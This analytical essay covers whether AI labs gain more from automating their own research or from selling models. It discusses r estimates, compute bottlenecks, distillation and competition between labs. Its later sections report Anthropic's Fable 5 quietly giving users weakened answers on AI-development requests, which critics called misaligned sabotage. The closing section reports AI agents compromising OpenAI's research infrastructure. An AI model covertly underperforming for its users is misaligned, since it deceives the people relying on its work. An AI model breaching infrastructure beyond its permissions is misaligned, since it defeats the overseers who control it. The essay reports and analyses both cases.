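METR still finds surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study otherwise. In its own survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. These can differ widely, because someone might work three times as fast on things that matter little. According to Kwa, respondents put their gain at about twofold on average. METR warns that people have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions like these.

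### The trial that showed people misjudging AI

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that shows how wrong such estimates can be. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's summary. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, so the tasks done with and without it should have been about equally hard. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor and the Claude models of the time.

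| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The programmers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would turn a true eightfold gain into a reported twelvefold one. It therefore can't explain the whole gap between Anthropic's polls and the two- or threefold gain in Kwa's calculation. The rest probably comes from people thinking about their best tasks, or from errors that have grown along with the technology.

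The trial is weak evidence of how useful today's agents are, because it tested models from early 2025 with programmers who knew their code very well and had only moderate experience with AI. In a later update, METR (2026) found that newer models do speed programmers up.

METR also explained in the update why it could no longer trust its old method. Many programmers now refuse to do tasks without AI, even for a study. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so a trial of everyone else would understate AI's effect. Programmers also run several agents at once and do other work while they wait, so the time they spend on a single task no longer shows how much they get done.

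## Would a lab gain more from automating research or from selling to the whole economy?

METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If faster research produces better models, and those models speed up research again, a lab might do best to turn customers away and give every spare chip to its researchers. If the gains soon run out, it would do better to sell the models it has and buy more chips with the money.

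### How research could compound

The best-known case for compounding comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI. In March 2025 it published a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without new chips. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate the size and speed of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

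Both works assume a future in which AI can do all the work of AI research. A lab that then halves the computation its models need can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips and set them to work on the next improvement. But each improvement uses up an easy gain. For example, labs have already removed duplicated text from their training data, and they can do that only once (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

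The balance between these two effects depends on a number called r. It is the number of times software efficiency (the useful work AI does per unit of compute) doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). Suppose r is 2:

1. Cumulative research doubles, so software efficiency doubles twice and ends up four times as high.
2. The same chips can now do four times as much research each month.
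3. The next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, because the lab is now doubling a total that is twice as large.
4. Twice as much research at four times the rate takes half as long.

In general, each doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, that ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. If the first doubling took a year, the next three would take:

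| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

An r only slightly above 1 therefore produces a very gradual acceleration. With an r of 2, the doubling times add up to no more than 24 months however many doublings there are, so the formula predicts infinite progress within two years. Real software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden's model includes a limit on how efficient it can become. It also accounts for AI researchers duplicating one another's work and for how much research speeds up at the moment AI takes it over.

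### Is r above 1?

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so economists estimate r from years when people did the work. Tadepalli compares the growth of AI efficiency with the growth of cumulative research. The compute that AI needs for a given task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the staff of frontier labs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. When staff grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so efficiency has doubled slightly more often than cumulative research. This gives an r of 1.07.

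The 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data fit either an explosion or a slowdown. Other estimates Tadepalli collects are no more decisive. Davidson and Houlden used 1.2, based on the history of computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got 1.89 for language models, and an older study of computer chess got 0.83.

The value of r may also be higher than history suggests, because many easy gains may remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that AI could bring many fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. His evidence comes from mathematics, where an upgraded OpenAI model began to answer long-standing questions one after another. But testing a new pre-training method requires a training run, which takes far more compute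 than checking a proof.

Tadepalli's main objection is that r isn't the only thing that matters. The usual models treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds the condition that AI must learn to do new kinds of research task quickly enough. Otherwise the tasks left to people limit overall progress, however efficiently AI does the rest.

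This extra condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete, as measured by METR, automates about 60% of the research work people still do. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time, and efficiency was the weaker of the two 80% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

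### Is today's AI good enough to start the process?

A lab deciding how to use its chips this year has not fully automated its research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI would have to help human researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs also triple, which is equivalent to an r of 1. Under these assumptions, the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

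The actual gain per point was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the first version of Claude Code. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, the gain was only 9% per point (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4). Cunningham and colleagues, who published this in September 2026, think the gain per point has been rising, so a lab could cross the threshold later.

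Crossing it might bring only what they call a "growth spurt". AI is likely to help most with the parts of training that are easy to test, and some of those have little room to improve. For example, a program already running at half a chip's maximum speed can only double its speed. Once AI has made those gains, progress depends on the parts it can't yet improve.

### What if experiments run short of chips?

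The calculations above treat research as thinking alone. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and running a million AI researchers does not create more chips. Whether this limit stops an explosion depends on how far extra thinking can make up for the experiments they cannot run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest labour and compute can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, the measure Kwa used for coding and other work. An elasticity above 1 means the two can replace each other fairly well, and one below 1 means each is of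 limited use without the other.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted compute directly. But frontier models have grown, so an experiment near the size of a lab's best model takes more computation every year. When they instead counted how many such experiments a lab could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

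The difference is enormous in practice. The standard formula combines the two inputs like this, where σ is the elasticity:

research = (½ × labour^p + ½ × compute^p)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves mean that labour and compute start out equally important. Suppose a lab then gets 100 times as much labour from AI and no more compute for experiments:

| Elasticity (σ) | Research with 100 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
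|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to the estimate that counts experiments) | No increase | No increase |
| 0.7 (labour and capital in US manufacturing) | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 (the estimate that counts compute) | 35 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers the lab runs. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

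At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but r has to be higher for progress to accelerate. For example, Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of research raises labour to the power of 0.55, so doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 46% faster. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Of the central estimates above, only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is high enough.

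It is hard to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two results because they had just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the assumption could badly distort both results, especially the one that counts experiments.

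### Can better thinking save experiments?

There is some evidence that more reasoning can reduce the chip time needed for experiments. In a test of research taste, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. They also tried a version that had to keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The more the model thought, the less chip time it needed to match a human expert. A lab short of chips for experiments could therefore spend some of its compute on planning them better.

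However, those experiments ran on a single chip for at most 40 hours. A model might design small experiments very well and still be unable to predict the results of a training run thousands of times larger. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that some of the most important past improvements helped mainly at large scale, so a lab that stopped adding training compute might gain much less from new improvements. They also give a more hopeful explanation, that labs looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips might find different methods.

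Anthropic's chief science officer has offered evidence for both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index because later stages of training had improved.

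This supports Forethought's view that better software can improve AI a lot without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a lab may need compute for a huge number of experiments to find the method that makes a modest final run so effective. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI likewise attributes the rapid improvement of its pre-training in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

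Automating research could even make a lab want more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because researchers and compute each limit how useful the other can be. Accounting for this brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's tentative 80%. The lab would have to pay for the extra chips, which gives it a reason to sell to customers.

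### The case for automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs across the economy. Their 2025 article for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, begins by arguing that formal research contributed little to past growth. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

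Labour spending is further evidence that a lab would gain more from selling to the whole economy. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research and development labour, so a technology that can replace workers has a far larger market outside the laboratory. A company also keeps only part of the benefit of its own research, because other firms learn from the results.

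Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research first and everything else later. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

They therefore advise labs to concentrate on ordinary office work, such as using a web browser and commercial software, because they expect it to be more profitable for the foreseeable future. Erdil and Barnett think a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only thinking, but they expect a shortage of experiments to stop it early. The 0.7 in the table above is a value they take from manufacturing for comparison, and they calculate that a similar value would end an explosion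 before software became ten times as efficient.

### How well does this apply to a lab?

The argument about profits applies less well to AI research than to research in general. A drug company has to publish a good deal about a new drug before selling it, whereas an AI lab can keep a training method secret and sell access to the resulting model. Rivals may still learn from the model or hire the lab's researchers, but the lab can profit from the improvement in the meantime.

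Medical research is also unusually hard to automate, partly because it can involve physical work such as handling toxic materials. Most of the tasks on Epoch AI's later list of AI research work are done on a computer, so AI could plausibly automate much of AI research well before it automated medicine. It would still need good judgement about which research to do, and today's agents often lack that.

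A different weakness of historical growth figures is that they show what a limited number of human researchers achieved, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if research effort rose a hundredfold. Erdil and Barnett partly answer this objection. They calculate that, even if research caused all of the productivity growth that more labour and capital can't explain, 1% more spending on research would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for 1% more labour. They accept that a technology used only to automate research would still be very valuable, adding at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

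Better models also take time to change anything outside the lab. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But a hospital or a bank that buys a much better model still has to decide which tasks to give it, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes.

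Slow adoption weakens both strategies. If customers need two years to reorganise around today's models, a lab can sell them only so much compute this year. For the same reason, a lab that neglects sales to build a model twice as good may not earn twice as much from it next year.

Automated research could also improve skills other than the ones customers need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan similarly see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If an AI system became excellent at speeding up training code but remained mediocre at managing a sales team, the lab's research would accelerate, but its revenue might not grow any faster.

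### An illustration: dividing 100 units of compute

A lab can pursue both strategies, because each helps pay for the other. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their model as another loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that the lab spends on compute to make its AI better still. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, has a similar trade-off between using compute to train better AI models and using it to run existing ones.

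A small example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A lab has 100 units of compute this year. Each unit used to serve customers earns enough to buy two units next year. Each unit used for research makes next year's model more useful. The lab wants to do as much useful work as possible next year. Useful work is the lab's compute multiplied by its model's usefulness, which is 1 for today's model.

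If the lab puts sales first, it gives 80 units to customers and 20 to research, and has 160 units next year. If it puts research first, it gives 40 to customers and 60 to research, and has 80 units next year.

| Situation | Sales first | Research first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow research: 60 units double the model's usefulness | **160 × 1.26 = 202** | 80 × 2 = 160 |
| Fast research: 20 units double it | 160 × 2 = 320 | **80 × 8 = 640** |
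| Slow research, and investors pay for 200 more units next year | 360 × 1.26 = 454 | **280 × 2 = 560** |
| Slow research, and customers can use only 50 units this year | 100 × 1.26 = 126 | **80 × 2 = 160** |

If the lab puts research first, it will have half as much compute next year, so its model has to be more than twice as useful to make up for it. The lab has 40 extra units of research to do that. In the first two situations, putting research first is therefore better whenever doubling the model's usefulness takes fewer than 40 units.

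The best split is less extreme than either argument might suggest. The lab should give customers about 87 units if research is slow and about 29 if it is fast. Even with fast research, it needs some revenue to have compute next year to run its improved model.

Investor funding strengthens the case for research because it makes the lab's future compute less dependent on sales. Very profitable sales can reverse this. If each unit of compute serving customers paid for ten units next year, putting sales first would again come out ahead in the third situation, by 1,260 to 1,200.

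The last row shows the effect of slow adoption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes a similar cap on the share of compute that can serve customers. In the example, the lab that puts sales first leaves 30 units idle. Moving those units to research would raise its result from 126 to 178, which is higher than the result of either original plan.

The shortage of experiments favours sales in two ways. It makes automated research less productive. It also makes each new chip more valuable to researchers, and the lab pays for new chips through sales, so a lab that expects compute to limit its research has reason to keep selling for the sake of that research. If thinking could easily replace experiments, the lab would have less need for next year's chips and could sell less.

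Anthropic keeps about two-thirds of its compute while customers wait, which is close to the research-first plan. That makes sense if it expects quick returns from research, or if it can rely on investors to fund much of its future compute.

It could also make sense if Anthropic doesn't know how fast research will pay off. In the example, a lab that wrongly bets on fast research loses about a fifth of what it could have had (160 instead of 202), while one that wrongly bets on slow research loses half (320 instead of 640). But putting research first also halves this year's revenue, and Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft more than $270 billion for compute over the coming years, whether or not its research succeeds.

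## How does research automation change competition between labs?

How a lab should divide its chips between research and commercial products also depends on whether a lead over rivals in AI research tends to grow or shrink. If leads tend to grow, a lab that falls behind this year may never catch up, so it should put research first even if it loses many sales. If they tend to shrink, the lab can sell more now and learn from the leader later.

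So far, leads have been short. Automated research could make them last longer, because it lets a lab benefit from a new model before rivals can buy or copy it.

### How a lead could feed itself

In the familiar version of the argument, the lab with the best model earns the most, orders the most chips and runs the most experiments, so it is the most likely to build the next leading model. This takes time. Anthropic orders much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so revenue from a model that leads in June may pay for chips that arrive long after rivals have released better models.

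Automation gives a lab a faster way to benefit from a new model than selling it. The lab's researchers can use the model to speed up work on the next one even if nobody buys it, and until the model is released, only that lab benefits. Anthropic expects such gains to compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because each researcher can direct far more work than before. If AI could build its own successors, labs could also use chips in place of scarce researchers, which would give the richest lab a larger advantage than it has today.

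A leading lab's rivals also have AI assistance, so the leader widens its lead only if its AI helps it more than theirs helps them, and if that extra help outweighs what rivals gain by copying the leader.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects work against each other. Lab A is six points ahead of Lab B on a capabilities index, about as far as Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend. Lab B's own research improves its models by 20 points a year. Each point of lead makes Lab A's research 4% faster than Lab B's, adding 0.8 points a year, or about 0.067 a month, to Lab A's progress. Lab B closes part of the gap each month by copying Lab A.

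| Share of the gap Lab B closes each month by copying | Lab A's lead after a year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 points |
| 5% | 7.3 points |
| 10% | 4 points |

The lead grows if copying closes less than about 6.7% of the gap each month, and shrinks if it closes more. Nobody has published the actual rates. The 4% figure is at least plausible, because Greenblatt's formula would give about 5% if AI had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over 16 index points.

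### How rivals catch up

Labs have often learned from one another's publications. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their language models on it. Competitors can also rediscover an unpublished method once a product shows that it works. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within about four months. Automation might make such rediscovery easier. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on unpublished research, the agents at least started with ideas similar to the original researchers'.

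Researchers also carry knowledge between labs. They can't take the code with them, but they remember which experiments failed. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May. The article also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. If agents, which don't change employers, ran most of the experiments, a departing researcher might know less about those experiments, although the people directing the work would still know which ideas had worked.

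Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a lab learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone. DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples it had produced while developing R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning instead.

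DeepSeek was copying its own model there, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic said the three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic has not given enough detail for people to fully believe its claims about distillation. He suspects that rivals mainly want the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. He guesses that a lab could stop a model from revealing that reasoning only by making the model much less intelligent. If he is right, a lab cannot sell its most capable model without exposing reasoning that rivals can use for training.

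Distillation copies a model's abilities, but not the training code, records of failed experiments or chips used to develop it. A lab that is behind can use distillation to get close to the leader, but needs its own research to move ahead. The risk of distillation also gives a lab with highly automated research more reason to keep its best model for internal use.

### Did leads last in 2026?

Revenue is the easiest lead to measure. The figure for OpenAI in early 2025 comes from The Information's reporting at the time.

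| | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About $4.3 billion | $1.16 billion | OpenAI, 3.7 to 1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | Anthropic, 1.7 to 1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | Anthropic, 1.7 to 1 |

OpenAI's large lead in sales lasted about a year, so earning more money was not enough to keep it ahead. Anthropic then took the lead, and its percentage lead stayed the same for a quarter.

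Model rankings changed faster. Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's model in late 2025 and prompted the "code red". In June 2026, Lambert called Claude Fable 5 the smartest model available to the public. Mowshowitz says Anthropic was in a rough patch by the third quarter, with people disliking three of its Opus models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still kept pace with OpenAI's, perhaps because companies that have built Claude into their software don't switch every time a rival does better on a benchmark.

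Investors also help a lab that has fallen behind in sales. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months. OpenAI may therefore have more chips despite its lower revenue, at least while investors cover its losses.

A lead in automated research could still be self-reinforcing. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue soon afterwards, as we would expect if such a lead reinforced itself. However, strong demand for coding agents could also explain the timing. Many of the chips that Anthropic's 2026 revenue will pay for have not arrived yet, so that revenue has had little time to affect research.

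Chinese open-weight models compete differently, since customers can run them without paying the lab that made them. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. This let it sell its own coding model without paying to train one from scratch.

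Adoption of these cheap models evidently did not stop Anthropic's revenue from growing fourteenfold in a year. Their larger effect may be to hold down prices. Anthropic's recent price cuts and discounts fit that explanation, though competition with OpenAI could also account for them. If cheap models are good enough for most tasks, the leading lab has to fund its research with revenue from the hardest ones.

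### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to stop customers from using its best public model to catch up with the company. It released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June with a 319-page system card. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a passage on page 13 caused the trouble.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording, in which Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. When a request touched on dangerous biology or hacking, Fable 5 told the user and passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For AI development, Fable 5 would answer the request itself, and the user would not know the answer had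 been weakened. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully", so a weakened answer might have looked like a normal one.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they used Claude about as much as the average organisation, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. They probably used it much more, so the true share would have been lower.

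Anthropic gave a safety reason and a commercial one. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also said that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that building the ban into the model would hold back "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

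The same system card rated the underlying model well below Anthropic's own engineers at automated AI research. But a model can speed up a skilled team, as Claude has at Anthropic, long before it can replace anyone on it.

### The objections

Lambert objected most strongly to the secrecy. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to him is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust the best model in his field. He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict dangerous uses openly and asked why it hadn't treated AI research the same way. If the model doesn't display a notice, a researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea or the assistant was at fault. Understanding AI reports that critics also feared the secrecy would stop academics from testing the model properly.

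Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the limits "secret sabotage" and argued that they greatly strengthened the case that AI safety is hype labs use to justify monopolistic behaviour. His suspicion is hard to test, because a lab could have chosen this restriction either to protect the public or to protect its lead. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares just over a week earlier, which gave it a commercial motive. But it had raised the same safety concern in its February risk report, months before Fable 5 went on sale.

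Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, was more concerned about a dangerous imbalance of power, which he thought Anthropic's policy would increase. He proposed that the leading lab stop using its own best model for frontier research, partly to avoid this imbalance. In the thread reproduced by Willison (2026), he adds that he personally wants to open up self-improving AI rather than slow it down.

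Howard's proposal would remove the leader's advantage, but it would also give labs less reason to build the best model, since the lab that built it would be the only one unable to use it for research. Anthropic has since accepted a much weaker limit. It said on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. After that, Anthropic can use the model for work that it restricts for customers.

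Neyshabur argued that someone developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of the work, and that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic replied that the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work.

### The reversal and what applies now

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it apologised and explained why it had hidden the limits. It said a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weak points. Anthropic had thought it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few mistakes, but it now called that the wrong trade-off.

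The change made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but said the company had not fully repaired the trust it had broken. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Anthropic also gave a new reason for keeping the safeguards. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead. This reason explains the limits on chip design better than the limits on an American university or start-up.

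By October the restriction also covered a second family of models. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and the others from its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model | What happens to a restricted request about frontier AI development |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | An Opus model answers, and the user sees a notice |
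| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 answers, and the user sees a notice |
| Opus 5 | No restriction of this kind |

These are the rules for Anthropic's apps. API users get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger a refusal, though Anthropic says false alarms are uncommon in this category. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has written nothing, to discourage people from repeatedly testing the safeguards. It is unclear whether Fable 5.2, released in November, has exactly the same limits.

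### The contracts behind the restriction

Anthropic says bans on building competing models are standard in the industry, and its two largest American rivals had similar rules in 2025. They differed in the details:

- **Anthropic** barred business customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models.
- **OpenAI** barred customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with its own. It let businesses use the output to train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they kept those models to themselves. They could also customise OpenAI's models through its own service.
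- **Google** barred developers from using its Gemini API to develop models that compete with it.

A coding agent's output includes the code it writes. A start-up that had Codex repair its training software could therefore breach OpenAI's restriction on using output, even if it never trained a model on Codex's answers. This limits how much a new lab can benefit from a rival's coding agent, even though it can easily buy one.

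A lab can enforce these rules only if it notices violations. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was normal in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI was easy to identify, but a company that hides behind thousands of false accounts is much harder to catch, which is why Anthropic wanted the model itself to enforce the rule.

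Open-weight models offer a way around such contracts. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distill it.

### Will labs sell research automation?

Labs already sell some of the tools that help automate AI research, such as Claude Code and Codex, which anyone can buy. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is more specialised. It writes many versions of a program, scores each one and builds on the best. Google used it to make an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025. Another specialised tool, AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana AI, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its code is free, but users still need a language model and chips to run it.

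A lab that sells tools for automating AI research earns money but may strengthen its rivals. Judging by Fable 5, a lab may be able to avoid most of this conflict by selling to almost everyone and restricting a few kinds of work. If the restricted requests, 0.03% of traffic, brought in the same share of revenue, they would have been worth about $5 million of the $17.0 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Even at ten times that amount, refusing them would barely affect sales.

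The greater harm is to the lab's reputation, and competition may limit how much a lab can restrict its products. AI researchers influence which tools their employers buy, and they can switch to Codex if Claude becomes unreliable for their work. That presumably helps explain why Anthropic reversed course so quickly. But customers gained only the right to know about the restriction, and if every leading lab adopted a similar one, they would have no better alternative.

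The most likely arrangement may be the one Anthropic uses for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, where customers can use the older model for any AI research but get restricted help from the newer one. As models improve, a lab could sell increasingly capable research automation while always keeping something better for itself.

### Smaller labs and universities

Research agents could help small groups a great deal, because small groups often lack engineering capacity. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran experiments well but judged them badly, so a doctoral student with better judgement might get good results from the same agents.

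A university group of ten would spend about $6 million over 250 working days at list prices if each member used as many tokens as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, before paying for any chips to run experiments. Automation therefore reduces a small group's shortage of engineers but makes its shortage of money matter more. It will probably help small groups most with research on small models, such as studying how the models work or testing them for faults.

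Anthropic's restrictions fall mainly on groups trying to build large systems. Will Brown, who leads research at the start-up Prime Intellect, said in Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips, complained that Fable 5's filters were already interfering with its work on running models efficiently. The firm does not sell a rival to Claude, so even a narrow restriction can affect people who aren't competitors.

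Lambert thinks the answer is to build better open models, and says the Fable 5 episode made his peers more determined to do so. He was encouraged that Nvidia had released an open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before. A university can keep using the same version of an open-weight model for years, study its parameters and repeat an experiment exactly, and no lab can weaken the model during that time. But the university still has to find the chips to run it, and the leading labs will be doing their own research with better models.

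## What could make a lab slow its research automation?

If a lab can always keep something better for its own researchers, it has little commercial reason to slow them down. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their research for a few weeks in 2026 anyway. OpenAI has published the most detail about what its researchers did instead.

### When OpenAI restricted one model

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it shut down the service that runs containers, the isolated environments its models use during training, and later restored it with many more restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, though some other research continued. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was done to test the new safeguards.

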